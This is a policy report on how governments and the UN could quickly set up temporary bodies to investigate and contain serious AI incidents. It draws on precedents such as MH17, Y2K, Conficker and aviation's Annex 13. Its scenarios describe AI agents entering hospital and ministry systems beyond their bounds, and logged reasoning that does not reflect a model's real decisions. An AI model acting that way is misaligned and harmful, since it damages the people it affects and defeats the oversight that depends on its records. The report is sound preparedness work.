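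The UN General Assembly used its power to create new bodies after the Security Council had failed to act on war crimes in Syria. In May 2014, Russia and China vetoed a Council resolution that would have referred the crimes to the International Criminal Court. On 21 December 2016, the Assembly voted 105 to 15, with 52 abstentions, to adopt resolution 71/248, which Liechtenstein had proposed. The resolution created the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism, which collects and preserves evidence and prepares case files for courts that have jurisdiction. Because the mechanism isn't a court or a prosecutor's office, it didn't need powers that the Assembly itself lacks.

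The resolution gave the Secretary-General 20 working days to write the terms of reference. Recruiting people and finding money took much longer. Catherine Marchi-Uhel, a French judge, became head of the mechanism in July 2017, more than six months after the vote. Under the resolution, the body initially relied on voluntary contributions, and it needed roughly $13 million for its first year. It did not move to the UN's regular budget, to which all members must contribute, until 2020.

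Russia argued that the Assembly had exceeded its powers, and Syria refused to let the investigators in. The mechanism built its files from outside the country, using material from governments, aid groups, defectors and refugees. National courts in Europe have used its help in prosecutions. Its staff did not enter Syria until after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The mechanism is still working ten years after its creation, so it is a poor model for a body that is supposed to close soon.

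Without the host government's consent, a General Assembly body would have a harder time investigating an AI incident than crimes in Syria. Many people carried evidence of those crimes out of the country, but an AI model's transcripts and training records may exist only on the developer's computers. Investigators would learn what the model did from the victims' server logs, but probably not why it did it or how much the developer knew.

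The UN General Assembly was also slow to set up its scientific panel on AI. It adopted the resolution establishing the panel on 26 August 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *UN General Assembly adopted resolution on establishment of Independent International Scientific Panel*. It appointed the 40 members 170 days later, on 12 February 2026. However, the panel was not a response to an emergency. The Assembly can approve a mission in days when the affected governments ask for one, as it did for Ebola in 2014.

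Two existing procedures can bring the Assembly together quickly after a veto. Since April 2022, its president has had to call a debate within ten working days of any veto. Under the 1950 "Uniting for Peace" resolution, the Assembly can also hold an emergency special session within 24 hours if the Council is deadlocked over a threat to peace. The Pact commits members to using both. These procedures make it faster to convene a meeting, but that was not the slowest part of creating the Syria mechanism.

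### The Secretary-General's own authority

The UN Secretary-General can appoint an envoy or convene a group of experts without a vote. In April 2022, Guterres set up the Global Crisis Response Group on Food, Energy and Finance to deal with rising prices after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. He recruited six heads of state and government as its champions and put his deputy in charge of a steering committee. The group was already at work when the General Assembly welcomed it the following month.

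A group like this is the quickest thing the UN can create for an AI emergency. It could bring governments and developers together within a few days and publish a shared account of what they know. It could not demand a company's records, and a government that disliked it could refuse to take part. The Secretary-General also has some reason not to antagonise the permanent members, since any of them can block a Secretary-General's appointment or reappointment.

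Money would soon become a problem. The Assembly normally lets the Secretary-General commit up to $8 million a year for unforeseen expenses that he certifies as relating to peace and security. Anything larger needs approval from budget advisers or a vote, or else must come from donors. The UN has little to spare. In June 2026, Guterres described an unprecedented decline in funding (Gungor, 2026, *UN system 'better equipped but under-resourced'*). The UN Chief Executives Board's *Summary of Deliberations* (2026) records that he had already warned the heads of UN agencies that severe financial constraints were an immediate risk to their institutions.

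### A decision of a standing organisation

An existing organisation with the right mandate can send a team without founding a new body, as the International Atomic Energy Agency did at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel, acted faster after Belarus used a false bomb threat to divert a Ryanair flight to Minsk on 23 May 2021 and arrested a journalist on board. Its council ordered a fact-finding investigation four days later. The agency's governing treaty already allowed this, so the members only had to decide to do it.

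Belarus withheld some evidence, and investigators could not complete their findings until they obtained recordings from a Minsk air traffic controller who had left the country. The agency's final report came 14 months after the flight. Existing legal authority saved weeks at the beginning but gave investigators no way to get records from an unwilling government.

The teams that Chatham House wants AI safety institutes to set up could work only where they were invited. The European Commission is in a stronger position because the EU AI Act lets it appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf. If it included experts from Australia or Japan among them, it would in effect have an international team with legal powers over the company behind the model. But the experts could examine only models covered by the Act, and confidentiality rules would limit what they could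 tell their own governments.

### An agreement among willing states

The criminal investigation of the MH17 disaster shows how quickly a few governments can set up a joint body. The crash killed all 298 people on board, 196 of them Dutch. Three weeks later, on 7 August 2014, the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium and Ukraine signed an agreement to create a Joint Investigation Team. Malaysia joined later that year.

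European treaties on legal assistance already provided for such teams, and Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, helped arrange this one. The members could share evidence directly, without sending a formal request each time. The governments kept the agreement's text confidential. They used their own police and prosecutors, so the team needed no separate organisation with its own budget. In September 2017 the five countries signed a memorandum on political support for a Dutch prosecution and on sharing its costs.

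In November 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence of murder and acquitted a fourth. The team suspended its work in February 2023 after concluding that it lacked the evidence to prosecute anyone else. It had established where the missile launcher came from and who had helped bring it to the launch site, but it could not make Russia produce witnesses or hand over the convicted men.

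The choice of members affected how far others trusted the result. Russia dismissed the team as biased, partly because Ukraine was a member and might have been at fault for leaving its airspace open. Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, also questioned the findings in 2019, although his country belonged to the team. A joint team on AI would face the same accusation if it included only the victims or only the developer's home government, and it would lack the evidence held by the side it left out.

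The United States could legally take part in some cases, because a 2003 agreement with the EU allows American and European authorities to form joint investigative teams. But these teams investigate crimes, and an AI agent's break-in at a foreign ministry may not be a crime under American law if nobody intended it. Governments would then need a separate agreement for a technical inquiry, with its own rules on trade secrets and on whether prosecutors may later use the findings.

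The United States and China would have to negotiate almost from scratch, and the natural place to do so would be the channel for AI incidents that they announced in September 2026. A memorandum between the two governments would not need approval from the UN or the US Senate, and either side could sign it in a day once they had agreed on the text. This is therefore the most promising route for an incident that involves both countries, but it would be of almost no use to other countries unless the two chose to share their findings.

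### An informal centre

The International Y2K Cooperation Center was set up in about two months, without a treaty and with no authority over anyone. Many computers in the 1990s stored only the last two digits of the year, and engineers feared that these computers would misread 2000 as 1900 and that power, banking or transport systems would fail. In December 1998, national coordinators from more than 120 countries met at the UN in New York and asked for a small centre to help them work together. It opened in Washington in February 1999 under Bruce McConnell, a former US budget official. It was funded by voluntary contributions through the World Bank and had closed by March 2000.

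The centre connected the coordinators, supported regional meetings and spread technical advice. As midnight moved around the world on 31 December, countries posted the status of their essential services on a shared website, so officials in Europe and the Americas could see hours before their own midnight that New Zealand and Japan still had electricity. McConnell's staff did not have to inspect anything, because each coordinator already had some standing with the ministries and companies in their own country.

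Few serious failures followed. The centre deserves only a little of the credit, and it is hard to say how much, because countries that had done relatively little repair work also avoided disaster that night. But the centre was cheap and fast, and it closed on time.

Y2K was a much easier problem to cooperate on than a rogue AI model. Everyone knew the deadline years ahead, the faulty code behaved the same way when engineers examined it, and no government suspected another of planting it. Companies were also less worried about admitting the weakness because all their competitors shared it. An AI centre of this kind would be most useful when many countries have the same technical problem and want to solve it, such as a flaw in a widely used agent that lets outsiders take control of it. It would be the wrong choice if the main question were whether a company or a government was hiding something.

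The United States strongly supported and hosted the Y2K centre. An American government might therefore accept an informal centre in Washington, with no UN resolution and no powers, more readily than any of the UN routes.

### The Emergency Platform

Guterres tried to make some of this improvisation unnecessary. In 2021 he proposed an "Emergency Platform" for worldwide crises, and he set out the details in the United Nations' *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023). The platform would be a set of protocols rather than an organisation. The Secretary-General could activate it in a "complex global shock", meaning an event that severely disrupts life for a large share of the world's population and has further effects in several sectors. His two examples are the COVID-19 pandemic and the rise in living costs in 2022.

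In outline, the Secretary-General would have consulted the president of the General Assembly, the president of the Security Council where appropriate, the governments concerned and the relevant agencies. He would have considered how severe, widespread and complex the crisis was and whether an existing institution could handle it, and then made the decision alone. UN agencies would have immediately lent staff from a list prepared in advance, under agreements they had already signed. The platform would have run for a limited period, which he could have extended, and he would have reported regularly to the Assembly.

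Guterres called this activation "automatic", which in practice meant that the Assembly would give its permission once, in advance, and would not have to vote again during the emergency. The word is a little misleading because there were no numerical thresholds for activation. Hoffman (2024), in *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform*, a policy brief for the Stimson Center, explains that thresholds were deliberately left out because such figures can mislead. Some participants in the debate wanted fixed measures so that politics would not decide the matter.

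The platform could have covered a very large AI emergency, because Guterres's list of possible shocks includes destructive activity in cyberspace and unforeseen risks. The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches would have fallen far short of that scale, as would a stolen model that attacked hospitals in 20 countries, unless the damage spread to other parts of the economy. The platform was also meant for high-level political work. Technical tasks would have stayed with the agencies responsible for them, and no agency is responsible for dealing with a runaway AI model.

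The platform would also have left open who was in charge. Guterres wanted participating agencies and the international financial institutions to cooperate with the Secretary-General and report to him on their part of the response, while remaining accountable to their own governing bodies. The World Health Organization and the rest of the UN had struggled with the same divided authority during the Ebola epidemic.

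The platform's starting costs would have come from existing resources. Hoffman cites some critics who said that a platform without new money would be mostly a public relations exercise. That seems too harsh, since bringing the right people together a month earlier can help a lot, but the criticism has become stronger as the UN's finances have worsened.

### The sovereignty objections

In the United States, Brett Schaefer of the conservative Heritage Foundation called the proposal a "stunning attempted power grab" by the Secretary-General. He expected the platform to hand authority to international officials and pressure governments through its decrees. Hoffman and his colleague Richard Ponzio replied for the Stimson Center that participation would be voluntary and no decision would be legally binding. They added that Guterres's text promises full respect for the sovereignty, territorial integrity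 and political independence of states.

Some developing countries worried about intervention in their internal affairs and insisted that any response require the affected state's consent. Others, as Hoffman describes, suspected that "complex global shock" would in practice mean a shock that hurts rich countries, and that a debt crisis confined to poor countries would never qualify.

Hoffman and Ponzio are right that the platform could not legally have issued a decree to anyone. But this would also have limited it in an AI emergency, where the hardest task may be getting records from a company or having servers switched off in a country that doesn't want to cooperate. A mechanism that respects every state's consent cannot do either.

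Schaefer had a stronger case about how a platform ends, and Hoffman and Ponzio accept that the question needed more work. Guterres wanted the Secretary-General to be able to extend a platform without a vote, so the same person would decide that there was an emergency, lead the response and judge whether it was over. Ending the platform after, say, 90 days unless the Assembly renewed it would have met much of this objection with few drawbacks.

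Another criticism was that the Secretary-General already had the power to do all this. The Global Crisis Response Group is good evidence for that. He lacked an agreed procedure and a list of people who could start work the next day, and neither requires a change to the Charter.

### From a platform to "approaches"

UN members negotiated the proposal during 2024 as part of the Pact for the Future. Hoffman's brief and the final text together show what they asked the Secretary-General to do in each version.

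| Date (2024) | Version | Request to the Secretary-General |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | Zero draft | Develop protocols and convene an Emergency Platform when a shock occurs |
| 14 May | First revision | Convene "emergency platforms" and develop protocols in consultation with states |
| 17 July | Second revision | Develop protocols with criteria for starting and ending platforms |
| 27 August | Third revision | Present such protocols for states to consider |
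| 22 September | Adopted Pact, Action 54 | Consider approaches to strengthen the UN's response "within existing authorities" |

The adopted text does not mention a platform, and Guterres did not get the standing authority he had asked for. Action 54 supports his role in convening governments and promoting coordination, and makes "national ownership and consent" a guiding principle. Africanews' *UN General Assembly approves blueprint to foster global unity* (2024) quotes Guterres telling the Assembly that the Pact included measures for "an immediate and coordinated response to complex shocks". That description is generous, because the text only requests that approaches be considered.

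Some countries resisted even this weaker version, though they objected to the Pact as a whole. According to the United Nations record of the meeting, Russia introduced a last-minute amendment with Belarus and Nicaragua, based on the Charter's ban on interference in internal affairs. Dawn reported that North Korea, Iran and Syria also supported the amendment, and that the Assembly voted overwhelmingly to take no action on it.

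Since then, the work has continued mainly inside the UN. An internal task team was in place by the end of April 2025, and by the end of June it had a short paper mapping existing mechanisms and defining terms. *Action 54(a)*, the UN's progress page, lists consulting governments in the last quarter of 2025 as the next step. No protocols appear to have followed by early December 2026. IISD reported that ministers and officials reviewing the Pact in July 2026 saw its formal review in 2028 as the opportunity to turn its 56 actions into measurable results. Anyone planning for an AI emergency before then should assume that the UN has the powers it had in 2022.

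### Would the United States take part?

The American government did not always object to this kind of planning. During the 2024 negotiations, the Biden administration said it appreciated the call for protocols on emergency platforms, according to Global Policy Forum's *Global Policy UN Watch* (2024).

By February 2026 the United States had taken a very different position on the UN and AI. It insisted on a recorded vote when the General Assembly appointed the members of the scientific panel. Its representative called the panel and the related Global Dialogue on AI Governance a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. Tunisia and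 Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because it doubted the independence of the Russian nominee. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to the Inquirer.

The Assembly's 117-vote approval of the scientific panel's members shows that it can staff an AI body against American wishes without much difficulty. The vote is weaker evidence that such a body could work in an emergency. The panel can write its reports from published research, but an emergency team would need unpublished logs from an American company, and an Assembly vote does not oblige the company to provide them.

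American opposition is also narrower than the vote makes it look. The same representative urged the UN to concentrate on its core missions, listing international peace and security first. A future American government could use that language to justify supporting a team if AI caused a military or diplomatic crisis. The Trump administration has also been willing to make arrangements on AI outside the UN, including the incident channel with China. It seems to object mainly to standing international bodies that might regulate American companies. A small team with one task and a closing date would be easier to defend in Washington, particularly if the United States had helped write its mandate before anyone knew which company would be involved.

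China voted for the scientific panel and has generally favoured a larger UN role, but it might still refuse to admit foreign investigators to a Chinese data centre. A government's position in the General Assembly is a poor guide to what it would allow on its own territory, so diplomats should find this out in advance.

### What governments can prepare

Most of the delay in these examples came from things that governments could have settled earlier. The Syria mechanism had a mandate on the day of the vote but did not have a head for another six months. The MH17 team was ready in three weeks because a European treaty had already described what a joint investigation team is and how its members share evidence.

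Drafting mandates in advance is probably the preparation that takes the fewest resources. Chatham House's example of an agreement prepared in advance is the Kigali Amendment of October 2016, in which the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, agreed to phase down a group of powerful greenhouse gases used in refrigeration. Governments had first proposed such an amendment in 2009. By the time the political conditions were right, negotiators had spent years on the schedules and exceptions, and they knew which countries needed more time or money.

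Kigali is an imperfect comparison because it was not an emergency, and it added to a successful treaty that already had its own fund and nearly universal membership. Companies also had substitutes to sell. AI has no treaty of this kind to amend. But a draft mandate for a temporary team is far less ambitious than a worldwide limit on refrigerants, and it could be a few pages long. Governments could agree beforehand on who appoints the head, how the team handles trade secrets, what legal protection its members have and when its mandate expires. They would leave blanks for the incident, the countries and the companies.

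Negotiating a standard text would also reveal disagreements before an emergency. If China would not accept a team led by a British official, for example, governments could learn this during drafting rather than in the second week of an emergency. However, negotiators might spend years on the draft, and governments might then ignore it because the real incident looks different. A short text with several versions, one for a technical inquiry and another for a team that helps to contain a model, would reduce that risk.

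A roster of experts is of little use if their employers may refuse to release them, so one of the best features of Guterres's proposal was signed agreements with the agencies that lend staff. AI adds a conflict of interest, since no company will want a competitor's employee reading its models' internal records. A useful roster would therefore rely heavily on safety institutes, universities and independent evaluators, and would record in advance each expert's security clearance and financial ties to AI companies.

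The money required is modest. If each expert cost $1,500 a day, including travel, a team of 30 working for 90 days would cost about $4 million, before computing and secure offices. The Secretary-General's allowance for unforeseen expenses could cover it if he certified a threat to peace, and so could a handful of interested governments. Governments would still need to set the money aside, which they rarely do for other emergencies. Pre-arranged funds account for less than 2% of humanitarian finance, according to allAfrica's *UN Launches Disaster Risk Financing Platform At COP31*. The platform, which six UN agencies launched in November 2026, uses insurance to secure money before a disaster. Insurers can tie a payment to rainfall or wind speed, but they have no comparable measurement for a misbehaving AI model, so a simple reserve fund would suit AI better for now.

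Pre-agreed triggers are the hardest to negotiate, because they commit a government before it knows whether it will be the victim or the host. They would be easier to agree on if they required only a small step. Governments could agree that if an AI agent has entered systems in several countries and its developer cannot confirm within 48 hours that it has stopped, their designated officials must hold a call within a day and ask the people on the roster to stand by. Sending a team would remain a political decision, and a government could still refuse, but it would have to do so on a call with the countries under attack.

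## What would a temporary body do in a serious AI incident?

A temporary body would have five main tasks: establishing the facts, preserving evidence, coordinating containment, helping countries with little AI expertise, and informing the public. Earlier missions did similar work, but governments usually controlled what those missions needed. UN staff could visit an Ebola clinic with the health ministry's permission, and air crash investigators can collect wreckage from a field. In an AI incident, the developer and its cloud provider usually hold the logs, the model and much of the expertise, so a team could start work within days and still have nothing to examine.

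### The five tasks

To establish the facts, the team has to find out which AI system is involved, what it has done, whether it is still running and whether a person is directing it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists three kinds of information that investigators need from developers and from the businesses that deploy their agents:

- **Activity logs**, which record what went into and came out of the model and the software around it.
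- **System documents and access**, which show how the developer trained and configured the model and what it changed recently. In severe cases investigators may need to use the model itself.
- **Tool information**, which shows what browsers, databases or accounts the agent could use.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) adds that investigators need to know which identity the agent used each time it called a tool. If the agent logged in with an administrator's valid account, somebody probably gave it too much access. If it got around the login, other organisations with the same software may be at risk.

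Logs may include the model's written reasoning, but this does not always reflect how the model reached its decision. Investigators may therefore want to rerun the incident with the same model version and settings, which usually requires the developer's help.

Evidence can disappear quickly because companies routinely delete records. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Anthropic in 2025 kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also had agreements with some customers to store nothing by default. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach in its own records, so a company with a 30-day limit could easily delete the evidence of a similar incident before finding it. On the first day, the team should ask companies to stop deleting relevant records, without waiting for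 agreement on who may read them.

Containment means deciding who switches off what, and in which order. The developer can cut off a customer, the cloud provider can suspend servers, and a hospital can disconnect its own systems. A temporary body would normally leave these steps to the owners of the affected systems. It would keep a shared list of those systems and ask each owner to act, so that one company doesn't restart a service while another is still removing the agent.

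A country with few AI specialists may not know what to ask the developer or how to check whether a system is safe to use again. The team could lend it a few experts and make sure it sees the same evidence as richer countries. Much of this help could be remote.

The public needs practical advice, such as which hospitals are open, and an honest account of what is still unknown. National authorities are better placed to give the advice because people already know them. The team would give all these authorities the same set of facts to use.

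### What the Conficker Working Group achieved

In 2009 a group of volunteers with no legal powers did much of this work in response to Conficker, a worm that had infected millions of Windows machines since November 2008. A worm is a program that spreads by itself from one computer to another. Every day, the infected machines generated a list of 250 internet addresses and tried to contact them for instructions. The worm's unknown author needed to control only one of those addresses to update the machines or use them in an attack.

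The Conficker Working Group set out to register or block every address before the worm's author could use it. Its members included Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics, the registries that manage internet domains, and ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system. According to the Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, the worm's author responded with a new version. From 1 April 2009, it would generate 50,000 addresses a day, spread over the domains of more than 100 countries.

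The group had less than three weeks to persuade those countries' registries to cooperate. The vast majority did, and on 1 April the group blocked all the addresses. Chinese authorities had agreed to help with the earlier versions more readily than members expected, although sharing data between China and the United States still caused conflict. The group stored its data about infected machines at Georgia Tech, a university that competing companies accepted as neutral. A team investigating an AI incident might need a similarly neutral place to store evidence.

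The lack of authority caused problems even among people who wanted to cooperate. Nobody could assign tasks to volunteers or hold them to account, and many had full-time jobs. In March, members accidentally left two or three addresses unregistered, which let more machines update. Nearly a million computers eventually moved to the new version. A week after 1 April, the author sent another update through direct connections between infected machines, which the group could not stop by blocking addresses.

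The group also failed to clean up the infected computers. At least five million still carried the worm when The Rendon Group did its interviews, because the group had no reliable way to reach their owners or to make internet providers contact them. It did not identify the worm's author either, though members considered that a job for the police. Most members who discussed the US government said it took information from the group and gave little back.

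The group's efforts to inform the public went badly at first. Journalists treated 1 April as a likely day of disaster, although the group itself had said that no major event was planned. Afterwards a member made a simple web page that showed users whether their computer was infected, and two large South Korean websites used a version of it. The page was probably more useful than the earlier publicity because it told people what to do.

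The Rendon Group relied on interviews with 15 members, who also reviewed a draft, so its praise for the group warrants some caution. The members' frankness about the failed clean-up makes the rest of their account more believable. They also recommended paying two or three people to keep track of the work. ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review* (2010) describes nearly a year of containment, after which the volunteers still had no agreed end point.

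Conficker's dependence on the domain system was a weak point, and the registries that controlled that system were mostly willing to help. An AI agent that depends on one developer's servers has a similar weak point. A stolen model running on thousands of private computers would be more like the infected machines that the group never managed to clean.

### Which capabilities are useful in most emergencies?

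The next emergency may not resemble Conficker, so it helps governments to know which capabilities they would need in many different scenarios. For each kind of crisis in their August 2026 study, Mengesha and colleagues chose three either-or features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and looked for scenarios that fit the different combinations. The paper reports 28 scenarios in one place and 29 in another.

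They defined a capability as an action applied to a target, such as containing a deployed model. They asked whether a government could improvise each capability in time, and scored its effectiveness and side effects.

The ranking of measures depends on what a government wants. One government might choose anything that helps without severe side effects, while another might count only measures that change the outcome. Mengesha and colleagues tried five such rules, and mobilising institutions and taking joint international action came out near the top under almost all of them. But when only measures that change the outcome counted, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed model qualified in 32%, the highest share. Conficker fits this pattern, since the working group's coordination helped mainly by getting the registries to block addresses.

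Mengesha and colleagues found that all but one of the 13 capabilities they rated generally needed preparation. They describe their ranking as tentative, and it covers only what national governments can do. The high rank of joint action therefore supports international coordination, but not necessarily a new body. Their easiest recommendations to carry out are to name a lead institution for each kind of crisis and to check which companies and allied regulators would really take part. Both would help with or without a new body.

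### Why separate the response from blame?

An engineer who dismissed an early alert may know what responders need to find out. If the responders are also collecting evidence for a prosecution or a fine, the company's lawyers will probably tell the engineer to say as little as possible. The responders might eventually get the information through a court, but too late to help anyone.

Civil aviation deals with this problem in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international air travel. Under Annex 13, the only purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent future accidents. States must keep the investigation separate from proceedings about blame or liability. They also may not release cockpit recordings or witness statements for other purposes, unless a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely damage to this or future investigations. States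 adopted the annex in 1951 but did not add the explicit rule on separate proceedings until 1994.

*Beyond Training* (2026) endorses an argument by the scholar Chatzipanagiotis that the EU should apply these principles to AI incidents. The paper warns that when operators, regulators and investigators are not separate, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. EU rules currently leave the investigation largely to the AI system's provider, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that providers have no specific duty to report what they find.

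Separating the safety investigation from any prosecution need not protect a negligent company, because prosecutors can run their own inquiry. After the MH17 disaster, the Dutch Safety Board investigated how the aircraft came down, while the Joint Investigation Team looked for the people responsible. Under Annex 13, requests for records also go to the original source where possible. In an AI incident, a prosecutor would therefore get the logs from the developer, and the company could not hide them by giving a copy to the safety team. Only interviews and the safety team's own analysis would need special protection.

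Separation would probably make individual staff more candid than their employers. A company may still fear customers' lawsuits, a fall in its share price or the loss of secrets to competitors, and a promise about how the team will use testimony does little to reduce those risks.

### One investigation with several states

Annex 13 also gives each state with a stake in an accident a defined place in a single investigation. The state where the accident happened leads, and it may delegate the work. ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the International Civil Aviation Organization, summarises most of the other roles. An AI version could look like this:

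| State in an air accident | Its place under Annex 13 | Closest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Where the accident happened | Leads the investigation | Where the harm happened |
| Where the aircraft's designer or manufacturer is based | Appoints a representative, with company experts as advisers | The developer's home country |
| Where the airline is based | The same | The home country of the organisation running the agent |
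| One that supplies information, facilities or experts on request | May appoint a representative | The cloud provider's country, or one that lends its AI safety institute |
| One whose citizens died or suffered serious injuries | Sends an expert with more limited access | The home country of foreign patients or other victims |

Representatives can examine the evidence, suggest questions and comment on the findings. In return, they must share what they know and may not reveal the investigation's progress or findings without the lead state's consent. Company experts can contribute under their government's supervision, which is better than excluding them or letting the company run the inquiry. Under US rules published by FindLaw, the National Transportation Safety Board represents the United States when an American-designed aircraft crashes abroad. The US government might accept a similar role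 in an AI investigation more readily than a foreign demand for an American company's records.

The arrangement does not need a large central team, and ICAO officials take part only if the lead state asks. According to ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigations*, representatives do not always have to travel. Taking part remotely should be even easier when the evidence is digital.

Annex 13 also covers serious incidents that the state where they happened doesn't know about. The state where the aircraft is registered or the airline is based must then notify that state, without waiting for complete information. A similar rule would have required the US government to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, although the US government would first have had to learn of it from OpenAI.

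Some parts of Annex 13 do not carry over well to AI. A crash normally has one site and therefore one lead state, whereas an AI agent can cause harm in several countries at once. Those countries would need to agree quickly on which of them should lead, perhaps the one with the most victims. Annex 13 also relies on every state having an independent investigation authority with access to the evidence. If the lead state does nothing, another state may ask it to delegate the investigation, and may proceed if it gets no reply within 30 days. However, this gives the second state no right to evidence on the lead state's territory. A country could similarly block an AI investigation by refusing access to its data centres.

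IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a guide from the airline pilots' federation, gives 30 days for a preliminary report and 12 months for the final one. That timetable seems reasonable for an AI investigation too, but the team should issue a warning as soon as it confirms a weakness that other agents could exploit.

### How could the team get company records?

Voluntary access is the fastest option if the company wants help, because the company can hand over records the same day. But the company also chooses what to leave out, as OpenAI did when it limited METR and Redwood to one week of the Hugging Face incident.

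National regulators can usually compel records only from companies with a presence in their territory or market. In the Grok case, the British regulator's authority ended at the border, according to Geopolitical Monitor's *Grok Shows the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like*. The EU AI Office has wider reach, but according to *The Law of Stop* (2026), its independent scientific advisers can raise concerns about a model but cannot compel access themselves. An international team would similarly need a regulator to issue the order, and would then need permission to see the results.

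Under the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, a member country that is preparing a formal request for data can ask another member to have the data preserved for at least 60 days. This could be very useful in the first hours of an AI incident, provided that both countries are members and treat the incident as a possible crime.

Governments and companies could also agree on access in advance. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed placing independent evaluators inside leading AI laboratories, with the same access as employees and a right to publish. These evaluators would already know the company's systems when an emergency began. But they might come to depend on the company's goodwill and would not have the cloud provider's records. *The Law of Stop* calls for outside evaluators to have enforceable rights to inspect models and safety documents, and to get answers from the supervising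 authority.

Access agreed in advance, with a national order as a fallback, is probably the best combination. The agreement should say who can make a request, which records it covers and how many hours the company has to respond. It would also need rules for three kinds of sensitive material:

- **Trade secrets:** investigators could read records on the company's premises or through a restricted connection, and take away only their findings. Nobody employed by a competitor would see them.
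- **Security information:** model weights would stay with the developer. Details of an unrepaired weakness would go only to people who need them to fix it.
- **Personal data:** companies would remove names and private messages from logs where possible, and patient records would stay in their own country.

*The Law of Stop* bases its safeguards on Article 78 of the EU AI Act, which requires authorities to protect confidential information. It adds that a provider should not be able to avoid scrutiny simply by calling material sensitive. During an emergency, someone such as a judge or an independent referee named in the agreement would have to settle disputes over what is sensitive within hours.

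Governments have secrets to protect too, and the United States and China might not let each other's experts examine their models. A small group with security clearance could examine the model and share only its findings with the full team. But this would weaken the main advantage of a joint team, since one side would again have to trust the other's account.

### An invented case: 60 hospitals in three countries

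In this invented scenario, a company rents cloud servers to run an AI agent. The company, the model's developer and the cloud provider are all in the same country, here called the host country. The agent gets into patient record systems at 60 hospitals in three other countries, and doctors can no longer rely on the files. The three countries have 30, 20 and 10 of the affected hospitals, and the country with 10 has no AI safety institute. All four governments agreed on a draft mandate and a list of experts before the incident.

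The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 is a partial precedent for disruption on this scale. A faulty update from the security company disrupted hospitals, airlines and banks around the world, as *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* describes. The cause was an ordinary software error, so responders did not have to work out what an AI agent was trying to do.

| Time | Who decides | Who has legal power | What the team of 40 adds |
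|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 6 | Hospitals decide whether to disconnect; the cloud provider decides whether to suspend its customer | Each affected government over its hospitals; the host government over the companies | Nothing yet, although officials ask the listed experts to stand by |
| Day 3 | The four governments agree on a mandate and a lead country | The host regulator orders the companies to keep their records | The first 12 members, working remotely, compile one list of affected systems |
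| Day 10 | The head of the team directs its work; governments decide on measures at home | The host regulator orders the companies to let the team read the logs | All 40 members are at work and can tell hospitals which files the agent changed |
| Day 30 | Regulators decide whether the agent may return to their markets | Regulators, and prosecutors in a separate inquiry | A preliminary report that all four countries have helped to write |

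At hour 6, the hospitals know that their files are wrong but not that an AI agent is responsible. The developer may have a record of the agent without knowing that the hospitals are in trouble. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, stress that escalation rules work only if it is clear who has access to what data at each stage. That evening, the cloud provider suspends the customer's account on its own authority, but the emergency continues because programs that the agent left in the hospitals' systems keep running.

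By day 3 the developer has identified the agent. The country with 30 affected hospitals leads the investigation, and the host country appoints a representative with advisers from both companies. The most urgent job is to stop the routine deletion of logs, which the host regulator can order without waiting for the rest of the team.

The full team has 14 people to study the logs and the model, 12 to work with hospitals, and six to help the country without an AI institute. Four more handle legal questions and personal data, and the last four manage the team and prepare public information.

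The hospitals begin to recover on day 5, at two a day, because staff have to check every file. By the end of day 10, 12 have recovered and 48 have not. If the team's list of altered files then doubles the pace to four a day, the last hospital recovers on day 22 instead of day 34. This saves 288 hospital-days of disruption, counting every hospital still disrupted at the end of each day. At $1,500 per person per day, the team would cost about $1.8 million a month, which seems good value.

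But most of that benefit comes from the logs. If the developer had sent all three countries an accurate list on day 4, their national cyber teams could have used it without an international body. The team is most useful if the developer will not share the list, the affected countries do not believe it, or one of them cannot use it without help.

By day 30, all the hospitals have been working for more than a week. The preliminary report explains what happened without assigning blame, and prosecutors request the original logs directly from the companies. The host country's regulator can restrict the developer, but the other three countries' regulators can decide only whether their own hospitals may use the agent. The governments then have to decide how much of the team they still need.

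### If the incident ends before the team assembles

Suppose instead that the agent left nothing behind in the hospitals. The attack stops when the cloud provider suspends the account, and the hospitals restore their files from backups by the end of day 2. The first 12 team members would start work the next day, when there would be nothing left to contain.

The governments should then cancel the full team. They would still need to know whether the customer gave the agent its instructions and whether the same thing could happen elsewhere. Five or six investigators could find out, or the host country's authority could lead an inquiry with representatives from the three affected countries. Either would depend on records that the companies might delete within weeks, so at hour 6 officials should ask the companies to keep them, even if the officials expect the attack to be over by morning.

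## How can it work alongside standing institutions without duplicating them?

A temporary body for an AI emergency would start work after many other organizations. In the hypothetical hospital case, computer emergency teams, health ministries, police forces, regulators and several companies would already be responding when the first 12 members of the joint team began. The team can avoid getting in their way if governments give it only the jobs that nobody else can do and put those limits in writing.

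Two earlier emergencies provide different models. In Syria, the United Nations and the world's chemical weapons inspectors divided the work of a single mission. During the COVID-19 pandemic, about ten health organisations kept their own roles and coordinated through a loose partnership.

### Four kinds of overlap

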